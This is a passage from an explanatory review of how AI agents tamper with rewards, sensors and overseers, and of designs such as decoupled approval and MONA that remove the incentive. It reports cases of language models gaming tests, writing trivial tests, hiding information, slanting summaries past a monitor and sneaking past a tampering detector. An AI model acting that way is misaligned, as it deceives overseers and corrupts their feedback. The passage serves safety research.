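A weaker property is being unriggable. The process is unriggable if every policy gives the same average of the reward functions the agent might end up with, weighted by their probabilities under that policy.

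Armstrong and colleagues give the example of a child who asks one parent whether to become a banker or a doctor and adopts the answer as its goal. The child finds banking easier, so success as a banker is worth 10 and success as a doctor 1. They turned this into a gridworld with twelve squares and trained agents in it by Q-learning. Money for a banker and a stethoscope for a doctor lie next to the starting square. The father is one square away and the mother two, and each move costs 0.1. An agent that asks neither parent continues to give the two goals equal weight.

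The researchers compared this standard agent with a counterfactual agent whose goal is whatever the mother would have said. They treated the mother's answer as correct.

| What the parents would say | Learning process | What the standard agent does | Standard agent, by its own reckoning | Standard agent, by the correct goal | Counterfactual agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The same thing, banker or doctor with equal chance | uninfluenceable | asks the father, who is nearer | 5.2 | 5.2 | 5.2 |
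| Banker or doctor with equal chance, independently | unriggable but influenceable | asks the father | 5.2 | 2.45 | 5.0 |
| Mother "banker", father "doctor" | riggable | asks the mother, then returns for the money | 9.5 | 9.5 | 9.9 |
| Both "doctor" | riggable | asks nobody and takes the money | 4.9 | −0.1 | 0.9 |

In the third row, the agent already knows what the mother will say, but her answer counts only once the agent has asked. So it makes a detour that lowers its reward by 0.4 whether its goal is banking or medicine. Armstrong and colleagues call this sacrificing reward with certainty. They prove that the best policy for an unriggable process never does this, while every riggable process would lead to it under some relabelling of its reward functions. In the last row, the agent avoids a question because it predicts that the answer would lower its score.

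An unriggable process can still lead to very bad behaviour. Suppose a coin toss decides which colour an agent plays at chess, and the agent is rewarded if that colour wins. Before the toss, the agent can press a switch so that it is rewarded if the other colour wins instead. The chance that it ends up being rewarded for white winning is one half with or without the switch, so the process is unriggable. But losing a game of chess on purpose is much easier than winning one, so the agent presses the switch and deliberately loses.

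Armstrong and colleagues also prove that, over a large enough set of environments, every unriggable process has the same average reward function as some uninfluenceable process, and so the same best behaviour. This must also be true of the chess agent's process. The formal property therefore guarantees that facts outside the agent's control determine the reward function, but not that they are the right facts.

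In practice, designers have to settle a great deal in advance, because a learning process that people can modify while the agent is running will almost certainly be riggable. They also have to define terms such as "parent" and "asking", which brings back the problem of the strawberry and the button.

### When the reward function itself is wrong

All of these designs protect the reward function or the process of learning it, but none ensures that the function rewards outcomes worth having. Suppose a cleaning robot has a fixed function that rewards it for each piece of rubbish it puts in the bin. The robot can't influence that function, but it can tip the bin out and earn the reward again. Everitt and colleagues don't count this exploitation, often called gaming, as reward tampering unless the agent also interferes with the reward function or the information it receives. The game-playing boat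 that spins in circles for points is also gaming its reward. It leaves the scoring program untouched and reaches states that the program overvalues, so its reward comes through A → S → R, the path the designers meant to leave open.

Gaming is a particular worry with reward models because a language model in training can exploit their bias towards irrelevant features such as length. Researchers have tried to stop these features from affecting the reward by adjusting individual neurons, correcting the score, or changing how the reward model learns.

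Song, Song and colleagues (2025), in *Causal Reward Adjustment*, correct the scores of a model that grades steps in mathematical arguments. In one of their examples, it gave 0.973 to a step requiring a number to be at least 5 and at most −5. They decompose the grader's internal activity into simpler features and look for ones that differ between wrong steps with high scores and normal steps. They then average over the suspect feature Z:

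adjusted score = 0.5 × (score if Z is present) + 0.5 × (score if Z is absent).

For example, suppose a wrong step written in textbook style scores 0.9 but would score 0.2 in plain style. A correct step in plain style scores 0.7 but would score 0.98 in textbook style. Without adjustment, the wrong step scores higher. Averaging each step's scores across the two styles gives the correct step 0.84 and the wrong step 0.55. Song and colleagues report less reward hacking and more correct answers on two mathematics benchmarks. The method needs people to label examples of hacking first, so it can correct only the kinds they have noticed.

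*Factored Causal Representation Learning for Robust Reward Modeling in RLHF* (Yang, Yang et al., 2026) presents CausalRM, a system designed to avoid naming the features in advance. CausalRM divides the reward model's internal summary of an answer into a "causal" part and a "non-causal" part, and calculates the reward from the causal part alone. A second network predicts people's preferences from the non-causal part, and training adjusts the division to make those predictions fail. A third network reconstructs the original summary from both parts, which makes the system less likely to discard information.

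| Test | Standard reward model | CausalRM |
|---|---|---|
| Picks the preferred answer, mathematics, unfamiliar datasets | 83.0% | 85.6% |
| Picks the preferred answer, dialogue, unfamiliar datasets | 59.7% | 62.3% |
| Accuracy lost to a planted phrase, dialogue | 11.4 points | 1.7 points |
| Correct answers from a language model trained on its scores, mathematics | 67.8% | 74.0% |

For the planted-phrase test, the researchers added an agreeable opening to 80% of the preferred answers in the training data and 20% of the rejected ones. CausalRM's average score also hardly varied with answer length, while the other reward models' scores varied a lot.

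One of those other models shows why the last row of the table matters most. It picked the preferred mathematical answer 66.1% of the time on familiar datasets, close to the standard model's 67.9%. But training a language model on its scores reduced that language model's correct answers from 66.9% to 48.0%. Reward models that perform similarly on fixed examples can therefore produce very different results when another model is trained to raise its score.

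These are good results, but the method can't guarantee that the "causal" part contains only what caused people's preferences. If length helps to predict preferences in the training data, the second network will force it out of the non-causal part, but the method doesn't keep it out of the causal part. The preference labels alone can't show whether people liked the length or something that came with it, for the same reason that User2's labels couldn't single out the strawberry. Yang and colleagues show that CausalRM resists two known biases, which is weaker evidence that it resists biases nobody has thought to test.

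### How often language models interfere with their graders

Several recent studies have measured how often language models exploit their tests or graders when working as agents. The studies count different things, and tampering is usually only part of each total.

Thaman (2026), in *Reward Hacking Benchmark*, gave 13 models from 2025 and earlier a set of multi-step tasks with shortcuts available. Individual models exploited the shortcuts in 0% to 13.9% of cases. Thaman counted six types of exploit. One of them, tampering with the evaluation, was the most common type for OpenAI's o3, which had an overall exploit rate of 11.8%. All 13 models had higher rates on harder versions of the tasks with the same shortcuts. Two models with no exploits on the standard tasks had rates of 1.2% and 1.8% on the harder ones.

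Newer models appear to tamper less, though the tasks differ too much for a direct comparison. *OWE-Bench* (Cole, Dimakis and colleagues, 2026) tested 14 current models on long engineering tasks and found attempted exploits of any kind in 38 of 2,912 trials (1.3%), with a highest rate of 5.3% for a single model. *Truthgate* (Ghosh, 2026) tested three current Claude models on programming tasks that no honest solution can pass. The models passed between 1.7% and 21.7% of the time, always by writing code to fit the faulty test and never by altering the test or the grader. In Everitt and colleagues' terms, they were gaming the tests, not tampering with them.

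Putting the grader out of the agent's reach helps a good deal. In Thaman's experiments, protecting the evaluation files, limiting access to other files and checking each step cut the average exploit rate from 6.5% to 0.8%, with no significant loss of completed tasks. Cole and colleagues graded the work with their own copy of the checking code, and no attempt to tamper with the grader raised a score. Both approaches remove the causal path from the agent's action to the reward function.

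The designs discussed earlier would leave that arrow in place and remove the agent's reason to use it. These benchmarks don't test that idea, because they take models as their developers trained them and change only the surroundings or the instructions. The gridworld results don't show whether it would work for language models either. A gridworld agent can use an explicit reward function to score predicted futures, but a language model normally has no separate reward function to consult after training. Developers would have to build the design into training, then check that the resulting model behaved as the theory predicts. Everitt and colleagues called for practical algorithms and tests of this kind in 2021. They argued that isolation and encryption would not be enough indefinitely, since a sufficiently capable agent may find a way around most defences.

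## Keeping the sensor relation fixed

A reward function that no agent can alter will still give the wrong reward if its input is false, for example, when the robot tapes a photograph over the camera's lens.

### What counts as sensor tampering

Everitt and colleagues model an observation at time t as

O_t = O(S_t; C_t),

where S_t is the task-relevant state of the world and C_t describes how that state produces the observation. An agent tampers with its sensor if it pushes C_t outside the range the designers intended. One of their hypothetical examples is a self-driving car that finds a bug in its GPS receiver. The bug lets the car appear to be at its destination, so it stops driving.

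The definition refers to task-relevant features because the relation between a sensor and the whole world is too easy to preserve. After the robot tapes up the photograph, the camera still accurately shows what is in front of it. A definition based on the whole state of the world would therefore imply that the robot had changed only the scene and not how the camera works.

The photograph breaks the link between the reading and the diamond. Everitt and colleagues loosely define this link by what would happen to the reading if someone intervened on the diamond just beforehand. This is in effect Lewis's test for seeing, which an untampered camera passes but a covered one fails.

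The sensor relation is harder to check than a reward function. Designers can feed a reward program any input and look at the output. A camera's input is a state of the world, so the owner has to remove the diamond to find out what the camera would show without it.

### The delusion box

In 2011, Ring and Orseau, in *Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents*, asked which kinds of agent would deceive themselves if they could. They imagined a "delusion box" between the agent and the world. At each step the agent chooses an ordinary action and also a function d, which the box applies to whatever the world sends back:

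observation = d(what the world sent).

The box changes nothing at first. Ring and Orseau considered four idealised agents that differ only in what they maximise and how far ahead they look.

| Agent | What it maximises | What it does with the box |
|---|---|---|
| Reinforcement-learning | the reward in its observations | sets the reward to its maximum |
| Goal-seeking | reaching a goal defined by its observations, soon | produces the observations that count as success |
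| Prediction-seeking | correct predictions of its next observation | produces a sequence that is easy to predict |
| Knowledge-seeking | what it learns about its environment | avoids constant use, because the box hides the world |

Let P be the probability the reinforcement-learning agent assigns to the box existing, and let r be its average reward without the box, where the maximum reward is 1. Using the box is worth at least P, and not using it is worth at most Pr + (1 − P), so the agent will use the box once P exceeds 1/(2 − r). For a robot that earns 0.7 by guarding a diamond, the threshold is about 0.77, and exploring can raise P as close to 1 as necessary.

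The knowledge-seeking agent behaves as intended, but its goal is too specialised to help with most tasks. For example, a robot whose only goal was to learn would have no particular reason to guard anything.

A reinforcement-learning agent can overwrite its reward and leave the rest of its observation intact, whereas the goal-seeking and prediction-seeking agents have to blind themselves. Similarly, Everitt and colleagues note that if the agent and the reward function share a camera, the agent loses information it may need when it fakes the picture. An overseer removes that deterrent by giving the agent one camera and scoring it with another.

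Ring and Orseau also let the environment rewrite the agent's code. They argue that, in a simplified case, the best reinforcement-learning agent then behaves exactly like an agent whose only aim is to keep its code intact. The delusion box already guarantees it full reward, so only a change to its code could reduce that reward.

Everitt and colleagues built a small version of the problem into their rocks-and-diamonds gridworld. The agent sees only four squares, and its reward is the number of diamonds in its latest view of the goal area. Stepping on a certain square adds a fake diamond to its view. The fake diamonds move with the agent, as if taped to its lens, and trying to add a fifth removes them all. The agent earns the most by filling its view with four fake diamonds and then going to the goal area, although the grid contains only one real diamond.

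### Rewarding the whole history

One remedy is to base the reward on everything the agent has seen and done, not just on the latest reading. Everitt and colleagues prove that a history-based reward function can always avoid sensor tampering if some deterministic policy reliably does the task. The function can check each action against that policy and stop giving reward once the agent departs from it. In the gridworld, it would reward an agent that takes one step up, then steps to the right, and then stops.

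The proof has little practical use, because anyone who could write this reward function could program the agent to follow the policy directly. Designers want a reward function that recognises when the task is done and an agent that finds its own way of doing it. A less rigid function might ignore all readings taken after the robot touched the lens. But then the designers would have to list the ways to interfere with a camera, and the robot might find one they had missed.

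History-based rewards also don't protect the reward function itself. Once the agent has installed a new function, the old one no longer determines the reward.

### Rewarding what the agent believes

Hibbard (2011), in *Model-based Utility Functions*, proposed that an agent should first learn a model of its environment and then calculate utility from the model. If h is the history of actions and observations and z a possible history of the model's hidden states, the utility is

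u(h) = Σ P(z | h) × u(h, z).

The agent therefore averages over what might really be happening, given everything it has seen and done.

In the diamond example, the reward would be the robot's probability that the diamond is there, minus the cost of its action. Suppose the robot checks the camera each morning. If it idled, then on half of all mornings it becomes certain that the diamond is there, and on the other half it becomes certain that the diamond is gone, so its average score is 0.5. Guarding scores 0.8 − 0.1 = 0.7. If the robot taped up the photograph, it knows that the camera reading gives no information about the diamond, so its probability stays at 0.5. The three scores match the owner's intended values.

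This works only if the robot takes its own actions into account. A robot that ignored them would see a reading of 1 and conclude that the diamond was safe. Hibbard therefore insists that the utility function depend on actions as well as observations.

In one of Hibbard's worked examples, the agent can directly observe a variable that keeps its value for four steps and then takes a new one at random. The agent scores 1 each time it predicts the variable's next value. If it keeps watching, it knows the answer on three steps out of four and guesses on the other, so its average score is 0.875. If it uses its delusion box all the time, it can only guess, and its average falls to 0.5.

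Hibbard's agent rejects the box because its reward depends on knowing the variable. The diamond robot's reward doesn't, so the robot scores 0.5 whether it idles or fakes the reading, and it has no reason to prefer an accurate camera. Hibbard acknowledges a similar limit for deterministic environments, where an agent with an accurate model can predict everything and gains nothing by continuing to observe.

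Other objections concern what the utility function refers to. *Avoiding Wireheading with Value Reinforcement Learning* (2016) points out that basing the utility function on states doesn't guarantee that an agent will avoid self-delusion, because the delusion can be part of the state and the function might value it. The function has to depend only on the world beyond the delusion, and it has to refer to the right part of the agent's learned model. Hibbard would give the agent a specification, such as a person's name, description and photograph, to match against its model. But the specification may match nothing, or several things, the difficulty Wentworth described for the strawberry.

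The model must also be accurate. *Wireheading, the Delusion Box and Model-Based Utility Functions* accepts this, but argues that agents with inaccurate models would fail in much simpler ways, such as trying to dry their hair with a pistol. That is a fair reply about everyday mistakes, but it does not cover a model that predicts every sensor reading correctly and contains nothing that corresponds to the diamond.

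### Reading the agent's beliefs

Everitt and colleagues examine what such a design would require. A program has to turn the agent's belief state, which is a set of numbers inside its predictive model, into a reward. Suppose the agent is 90% sure the diamond is there. One model might store this as (0.9, 0.1) and another as (0.1, 0.9). A reward function written for the first model, if used with the second, would reward the agent for being sure the diamond was gone.

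Further training or the agent itself could change the model in this way. As with changes to the reward function, a TI-considering agent may therefore have a reason to protect its predictive model from updates, or to ensure that any update comes with a matching change to its reward function. A TI-ignoring agent has no such reason if the reward function is fixed and the model affects the world only through the agent's actions.

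Even if the format never changes, the reward function has to determine from the belief state whether the task is done. If it misclassifies some belief states, the agent can gain reward by entering them. The agent would then exploit the program that reads its beliefs, much as it might have exploited the camera. This design therefore depends on being able to detect tampering from a model's internals.

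The belief state must also contain the answer. In the gridworld, the agent's view is clear at first, and the agent can restore it by trying to add a fifth picture. Training a model to predict future views therefore encourages it to track the real diamond. But if the photograph in front of the owner's camera could never come off, no later reading would depend on the diamond, and a model trained only to predict readings could stop tracking it.

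### When the sensor needs repair

The remedies so far aim to stop the agent from gaining by changing what it sees. But a sensor relation may be faulty to begin with. Suppose the owner's camera is dead on 30% of nights, at random, and then reads "absent" whether or not the diamond is there. The robot can repair it for an extra penalty of 0.1. Taping a photograph over the lens doesn't change what a dead camera reads.

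| Action | Ordinary reward | Reward with the camera held at baseline | Diamond minus cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Idle | 0.35 | 0.35 | 0.50 |
| Guard | 0.46 | 0.46 | 0.70 |
| Guard and repair | 0.60 | 0.36 | 0.60 |
| Fake | 0.70 | 0.35 | 0.50 |
| Repair and fake | 0.90 | 0.25 | 0.40 |

Guarding leaves the diamond in place 80% of the time and the camera works 70% of the time, so the average reading is 0.56 and the reward is 0.46. After a repair, the average reading is 0.8 and the reward is 0.60 after subtracting the total penalty of 0.2.

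If the owner holds the camera at its idle baseline, the robot gets no credit for the repair but still loses points for it. Its score with the repair falls to 0.36, so it never repairs the camera. Holding the camera at its intended, working setting doesn't help either, because guarding alone would then score 0.7 and guarding with a repair 0.6.

The last column also omits any benefit from repair, because it includes only the diamond. But an owner normally has some use for an accurate reading. With the unreliable camera and a robot that guards, the owner gets a false alarm on 24% of mornings (0.8 × 0.3). Repair is worthwhile if avoiding each false alarm is worth more than about 0.42 to the owner.

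Ordinary reward encourages the robot to repair the camera, but it encourages faking even more, and the best plan under that reward is to repair the camera and then cover it. Cutting the arrow from A to C removes the incentive to repair as well as the incentive to fake.

The definition of sensor tampering distinguishes a repair from a photograph, since a repair brings the relation back into its intended range and a photograph takes it out. To reward only the repair, the owner could lift the diamond off its pedestal, put it back, and give the reward if the camera's reading changes to match each time. For this test to work, the robot must not be able to take the photograph down for the test and put it up again afterwards.

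### When a helpful assistant hides information

Repairing a sensor lets the owner see more. *Observation Interference in Partially Observable Assistance Games* (Emmons, Oesterheld and colleagues, 2025) asks whether an assistant that wants exactly what a person wants would ever need to let the person see less. In an assistance game, the two share one reward function, but only the person knows what it is. Each may also see things the other does not.

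An action interferes with the person's observations if some other action would have the same effect on the world and the same immediate reward, but would give the person strictly more information. One signal is more informative than another if someone who did not know the state of the world could produce the second from the first, but not the first from the second. In the original diamond example, faking counts as interference because it affects the diamond exactly as idling does, and anyone could produce its constant reading of 1 by ignoring an honest reading. The definition doesn't cover a failure to repair the camera, because repairing it gives a lower immediate reward.

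Emmons and colleagues prove that an assistant never needs to interfere with what a person observes if the person acts optimally and the assistant knows nothing the person doesn't. In their example, an assistant installs software that has a 50% chance of working, and the person then decides whether to run an experiment. Running it gains 1 if the software works and loses 2 if not. The assistant can turn on logging before the installation, which lets the person see any error. Without the log, the person's best choice is not to run the experiment, which yields 0. With the log, the person can run it only when the software works, which yields 0.5 on average. An assistant that shares the person's goal therefore reveals its failures, whereas training on human ratings can reward a model for hiding them.

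The result changes when the assistant has private information. Suppose someone wants to install CUDA, which lets programs use a graphics processor, and asks for a list of available versions. Only the assistant knows which versions are compatible with the other software on the machine, and it can influence the person only by removing versions from the list. If four versions are available and one is compatible, the person picks the compatible one a quarter of the time from the full list, and every time if the assistant removes the other three. In this game, every optimal pair of policies requires the assistant to interfere.

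The assistant doesn't need to interfere with the person's observations if it can tell them which versions work. Emmons and colleagues prove that when the channel from assistant to person is free and unlimited, there is always an optimal solution without interference. They add that real messages take time to read and that people may misunderstand them.

Emmons and colleagues compare whole policies to reconcile this with the classic result that extra information never hurts a person who decides alone. A person who knows that the assistant removes exactly the incompatible versions learns more from the short list than from the full one. When interference is defined in terms of policies, some optimal solution always avoids it. But this depends on the person knowing the assistant's policy. An overseer who suspects that the assistant removes versions for its own reasons can't read the short list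 this way.

The assistant might also interfere to learn what the person wants. For example, suppose a person chooses between two computers, both designed for ordinary processors. The assistant disguises one as a graphics machine and watches which the person picks, because it will later have to make such a choice for them. This counts as interference even when one compares whole policies. The person could reveal the preference without being deceived, for example by always choosing the left-hand machine to mean "graphics", but few people would do that unprompted. If the person and the assistant can communicate in both directions, the assistant doesn't need to interfere.

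A final reason to interfere is that people make mistakes. Emmons and colleagues model a person who chooses an option of value v with probability proportional to e^(βv), where a higher β means fewer mistakes. The person has to choose between two settings for a command. The worse one is worth 0 and the better one is worth 1 or 7, with equal probability. A long manual gives the exact values, while a short summary says only which setting is better. For β = 1, the results are:

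| What the person reads | Apparent choice | Chance of choosing correctly | Average value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Summary | 4 or 0 | 98.2% | 3.93 |
| Manual, small difference | 1 or 0 | 73.1% | 0.73 |
| Manual, large difference | 7 or 0 | 99.9% | 6.99 |

The manual averages 3.86, slightly less than the summary. Someone who reads the manual makes more mistakes when the difference is small, and the loss from these mistakes outweighs the gain when the difference is large. Emmons and colleagues prove that a game with this property exists for every positive β, even if neither side has private information.

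The paper also reports a simulation of a shopping game with five products. Each product's value is the sum of two random numbers between 0 and 1. The person sees the first number, and the assistant sees the second for some of the products. The assistant can hide products, and the person then chooses from what remains, with some errors. The simulation ran 30,000 trials for each setting.

When the person chose almost at random, the assistant did best by hiding four of the five products, in effect making the choice for the person. As the person became more reliable, hiding too many products destroyed useful information. An assistant with no private information did only harm by hiding products, and the more private information it had, the more it gained from hiding them.

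The simulation covers a single game and uses a formula in place of real people. The theorems are more general, but their results about helpful interference assume that the assistant shares the person's goals. Overseers usually watch an AI system because nobody is sure that it does. They could give the system a way to report what it knows and ask for what it needs, and then treat interference with the sensors as suspect.

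### Faulty readings and changed mechanisms

When a reading looks wrong, the overseer has to work out whether the sensor has failed or the world has changed. In *Root Cause Analysis of Measurement and Mechanistic Anomalies*, Suhr, Kaltenpoth and Vreeken (2026) distinguish the two by their different effects on the rest of a causal graph.

Their model gives each variable a true value X* and a recorded value X, which are normally equal. A measurement anomaly replaces only the recorded value. A mechanistic anomaly replaces the true value, and the change can spread to everything downstream:

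- X = (1 − W) × X* + W × (a random faulty reading)
- X* = (1 − Z) × f(direct causes, noise) + Z × (a random abnormal value)

W is 1 if there is a measurement anomaly, and Z is 1 if there is a mechanistic one. Otherwise both are 0.

A valve controls the pressure in a pipe, and the pressure controls the flow. One day the pressure gauge reads far too low for the valve's position. If the flow has dropped as well, the pressure really did fall, and something has changed between the valve and the pressure. If the flow is normal, the gauge is probably wrong. Otherwise, two mechanisms changed at once and their effects happened to cancel out. If each fault has an independent chance of 1 in 1,000, a single fault is about 1,000 times as likely as two. Suhr and colleagues build this preference for fewer faults into their model.

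The method assumes that:

- the causal graph is known, or can be learned from the data
- no hidden cause affects two or more of the variables
- anomalies are rare and independent of each other
- no recorded value feeds back into the system.

Under further assumptions about the form of the equations and the noise, Suhr and colleagues prove that the data almost always determine how often each kind of anomaly occurs at each variable. The exception is a variable with nothing downstream, where no amount of data can separate faulty readings from abnormal true values if they look alike. Individual cases can still be misclassified at any variable, because a rare but normal event may look like a fault.

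In the original example, the diamond affects only the camera's reading. A reading of "absent" could therefore mean a theft or a dead camera, and the owner can't tell which. A scale under the diamond would help, because a theft changes the weight and a dead camera does not.

Deliberate tampering is harder to diagnose. Suppose thefts are rare, but a thief takes the diamond on a night when the robot has covered the lens. The camera reads "present" and the scale reads "empty". The true explanation requires two unusual events, a theft and a covered lens, while a broken scale requires only one. A method that prefers fewer faults would conclude that the scale is broken, even though it is the only instrument giving a correct reading. If the robot covered the lens every night, the method would learn to treat the faked readings as normal.

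Suhr and colleagues turned their model into an algorithm called CALI, which starts by assuming every record is normal. It marks a value as anomalous only if this improves the fit by more than the penalty for assuming another fault. On problems with three variables, it did almost as well as checking every possible combination and took 48 seconds instead of about 20 minutes.

They then tested CALI on data from real systems, to which they had added anomalies. In a laboratory apparatus with a known causal graph, CALI found about 90% of the affected variables when the anomalies were of medium strength. On cell-signalling data with weaker anomalies, every method found few of them, but when CALI found one, it usually identified the type correctly.

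CALI did worst when arrows in its graph were missing or reversed. Its performance on the laboratory data fell when it had to use a learned graph, because the learned graphs contained fewer than a fifth of the true arrows. Reversing 20 arrows in the correct graph lowered the share of affected variables it found by 11 to 14 percentage points, while adding 20 false arrows made almost no difference. This sensitivity is a concern for an overseer who doesn't know every way a robot can affect the world.

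Suhr and colleagues also ran CALI on 5,000 New York taxi trips from January 2015. These are four of the anomalies it was most confident about:

| Recorded distance (miles) | Straight-line distance | Minutes | Fare | CALI's diagnosis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3.9 | 3.16 | 94.65 | $10.00 | time recorded wrongly |
| 9.4 | 0.01 | 0.20 | $2.50 | distance recorded wrongly |
| 1.8 | 1.39 | 8.48 | $52.00 | fare set by a different process |
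| 0.0 | 0.06 | 0.75 | $220.00 | fare set by a different process |

The taxi in the second row would have had to travel at more than three times the speed of sound. The $52 charge is legitimate, because it is the flat fare for trips to or from Kennedy airport. The $220 charge, for a trip of under a minute, may be fraud. CALI gives both charges the same diagnosis because it detects that something other than the usual process set the fare, but can't detect whether anyone authorised it.

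## Judging an action before its consequences arrive

The defences described so far score an action after it has taken effect, when it may already have changed the camera, the reward code or the overseer. An overseer could instead score each action when the agent proposes it. The diamond's owner might ask the robot each evening what it plans to do, estimate the chance that the diamond will survive, and subtract the cost. Guarding would then score highest. The photograph can't raise the score, because the owner decides it before the photograph goes up.

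Researchers call this kind of score "approval". It is the overseer's judgement of an action, including the later consequences the overseer expects. An agent trained on approval can be myopic, meaning it takes whichever action scores best now and ignores later scores.

### Asking about a different action

Approval in advance is slow, because the agent has to wait for a person at every step. If the agent acts first and the overseer answers later, the action may corrupt the overseer's evaluation of it. *Avoiding Tampering Incentives in Deep RL via Decoupled Approval* (Uesato, Kumar and colleagues, 2020) proposes that the agent instead draw two actions independently from its current policy at each step. It performs one, asks the overseer about the other, and learns only from the answer.

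The smallest example has two actions. The overseer's true approval is 1 for the desired action and 0 for the corrupting one, but performing the corrupting action adds 10 to whatever approval is reported. Suppose the agent currently chooses each action half the time.

| | Desired action | Corrupting action |
|---|---|---|
| True approval | 1 | 0 |
| Observed approval, if the agent asks about the action it performs | 1 | 10 |
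| Average observed approval, if it asks about a separate draw | 6 | 5 |

In the last row, the agent performs the corrupting action half the time whichever action it asks about, so both averages rise by 5. If it performs the corrupting action with probability p, the averages are 1 + 10p for the desired action and 10p for the corrupting one. The desired action's average is always higher by 1, so training makes the corrupting action rarer.

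This depends on an assumption about how corruption enters. In symbols,

observed approval = δ(s, k) + c(s′),

where δ(s, k) is the true approval for action k in state s, and c(s′) is an amount that depends on the state s′ that the performed action leads to. The corruption has to add the same amount to every answer, whatever the question. Uesato and colleagues think this is too strong for many real settings. It fails for what they call self-aggrandizing actions, which raise the approval only for questions about themselves. If the corrupting action added 10 only to questions about itself, its average would be 10p and the desired action's would be 1. Training would then favour the corrupting action once p exceeded 0.1. An agent that rarely tried the action would still learn to avoid it, which fits the researchers' suggestion that the method might tolerate such actions if they are improbable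 enough.

The method can also fail when the assumption holds. One version uses Q-learning, which keeps a running estimate of each action's approval. When the agent's policy favours the corrupting action, the agent performs that action and asks about it more often. Over training, inflated answers therefore coincide with questions about the corrupting action, although the questions don't cause the inflation. Uesato and colleagues corrected for this by giving more weight to answers about actions the agent seldom asks about. The agent preferred the desired action more than 80% of the time in 98 of 100 runs with the correction, in 15% of runs without it, and in no runs when the agent asked about the action it performed.

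### Feedback that an agent can pick up and carry

*REALab* (Kumar, Uesato and colleagues, 2020) describes a simulated 3D world for testing such designs. Most simulators deliver the reward through a channel that the agent can't tamper with. In REALab, the distance between two blocks on the floor represents the feedback, and the agent can push or carry the blocks. Moving one block corrupts a single reading, while moving the other corrupts every later reading too.

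Uesato and colleagues trained agents on a task with small apples worth 1 and a large apple worth 10 behind a locked door. They counted an episode as tampering if the observed feedback ever differed from the true feedback by more than 10.

| Agent | Episodes with tampering | Average true return |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary reinforcement learning | 78% | 1.0 |
| The same, with a penalty from a tampering detector | 84% | 1.2 |
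| Approval of the action performed, Q-learning | 26% | 9.5 |
| Decoupled approval, Q-learning | 12% | 11.9 |
| Approval of the action performed, policy gradient | 18% | 13.4 |
| Decoupled approval, policy gradient | 6% | 13.7 |
| Ordinary reinforcement learning with feedback it can't touch | 6% | 14.8 |

The ordinary agent went straight to the blocks and ignored the apples. Most of the improvement came from switching to myopic training on approval. Agents trained this way collected apples as intended and moved the blocks only when they happened to pass nearby. Decoupling reduced tampering further, and with policy gradients it lowered the rate to that of an agent with nothing to gain from the blocks. The remaining 6% is probably accidental, since the overseer did not try to recognise or punish tampering.

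The detector's results show why a design might avoid relying on punishment. It caught every case of tampering by an ordinary agent that it had not seen before. But when the researchers trained an agent against it, the agent learned to move each block a little at a time and tampered undetected in 46% of episodes.

The figures come from only two training runs per agent, and the overseer was unrealistically good because it was a neural network that had already learned the task from uncorrupted rewards. A human overseer would have to judge actions the agent never performs, without seeing their outcomes.

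### One step at a time

The REALab agents that asked about their own actions were already close to MONA, whose name stands for Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval. Under *MONA*, an agent in state s ignores later rewards and chooses the action a that maximises

r_I(s, a) + r_A(s, a),

where r_I is the immediate reward and r_A is the overseer's estimate of how much the action improves future prospects. The overseer makes this estimate without seeing what the action leads to.

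Judging an action before its consequences arrive is meant to prevent multi-step reward hacking, in which an agent needs two or more steps to get a high return by undesired means and no single step is enough. For example, a robot might cover its camera with a photograph tonight and collect the reward tomorrow. If tomorrow's reward doesn't count towards tonight's action, the robot has no reason to put up the photograph, even if its owner would never have noticed it.

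Researchers at Google DeepMind tested this in a gridworld called Camera Dropbox. The agent pushes boxes around a four-by-four grid with a hole in the bottom left corner, while a camera watches the hole from the far end of the bottom row. Each box pushed into the hole adds 1 to the reward, and each step subtracts 0.01. The designers want exactly one box in the hole, and the episode ends when the camera sees a box go in. But the agent can block the camera with one box, push the other into the hole unseen, and then push in the first.

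For example, suppose the intended route takes 5 steps and the trick takes 15. The intended route then earns 0.95 and the trick earns 1.85. The designers' own scoring gives 1 for the first box and −1 for the second, so the trick scores −0.15.

In this experiment, the overseer approved of an action according to how valuable the next state would be to someone who then finished the task properly. A push towards the hole leaves 4 steps, so it scores −0.01 + 0.96 = 0.95. If a push towards the camera's line of sight would leave 7 steps of honest work, it scores −0.01 + 0.93 = 0.92. The agent therefore pushes the box towards the hole. The overseer doesn't need to recognise the other push as the start of a trick, because it looks like a detour.

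An agent that looked one step ahead did the task as intended, while agents that looked further ahead learned to block the camera. When the researchers added random noise to the approval, agents had to look further ahead to do the task reliably, but at some horizons they still performed well without hacking. Without approval, short-sighted agents failed to do the task.

The team also trained neural networks in the same gridworld. *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox* (Heath, 2026) gives the final rates, taken from the data the team released. After ordinary training, the agent hacked in 91.5% of episodes and behaved as intended in 7.7%. With MONA, it hacked in 0.0% and behaved as intended in 99.9%. MONA also corrected a network that initially hacked in every episode, so it does more than keep an agent from discovering the hack.

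### Easy tests and slanted summaries

The other two experiments used a language model, Gemini 1.5 Flash, on two-step tasks. In one, the model wrote ten tests for a programming problem and then wrote code to pass them. Another model scored the tests for validity and correctness, but not for coverage. The code's score depended on the share of those tests it passed, with a small penalty for length.

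After about 500 training steps, the ordinarily trained model was asked for code to sort a list. It wrote the same test ten times, using a list that was already in order, and then wrote a function that passed them by returning its input unchanged. The model trained with MONA wrote a function that sorted the list. Over ten runs of each method, the ordinarily trained models scored higher than the MONA models on the tests they wrote themselves, but lower on a separate set that the researchers had held out.

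In the remaining experiment, the model summarised a loan application, then accepted or rejected it from the summary alone. A monitor penalised any mention of the applicant's nationality in the summary. The researchers constructed the data so that nationality predicted the "correct" decision every time and the applicant's cash flow predicted it 70% of the time. A correct decision earned 1 and a wrong one −1, so a model that ignored nationality could average at most 0.7 − 0.3 = 0.4.

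The ordinarily trained model scored well above 0.4, although the monitor almost never flagged it. The model had learned to describe the same finances more favourably for Welsh applicants, whom the data marked for acceptance, than for English ones. Its score fell sharply when the researchers changed only the nationality in the applications. The MONA model scored about 0.4 with or without this change.

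The monitor probably did not cause the model to hide nationality. In one run, the researchers accidentally reversed the monitor's score, so that mentioning nationality earned a reward, and the model still conveyed it through tone. They suspect the model was already reluctant to mention nationality before this training.

### Process, outcome and the direction of credit

Outcome-based evaluation scores what an agent achieves, while process-based evaluation scores how it goes about the task. A common form of process-based evaluation rewards a model for each correct step in a mathematical argument. MONA can resemble this method, but it prevents later rewards from reinforcing earlier steps, which scoring steps separately doesn't do.

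| | Later rewards count towards earlier steps | Each step gets only its own score |
|---|---|---|
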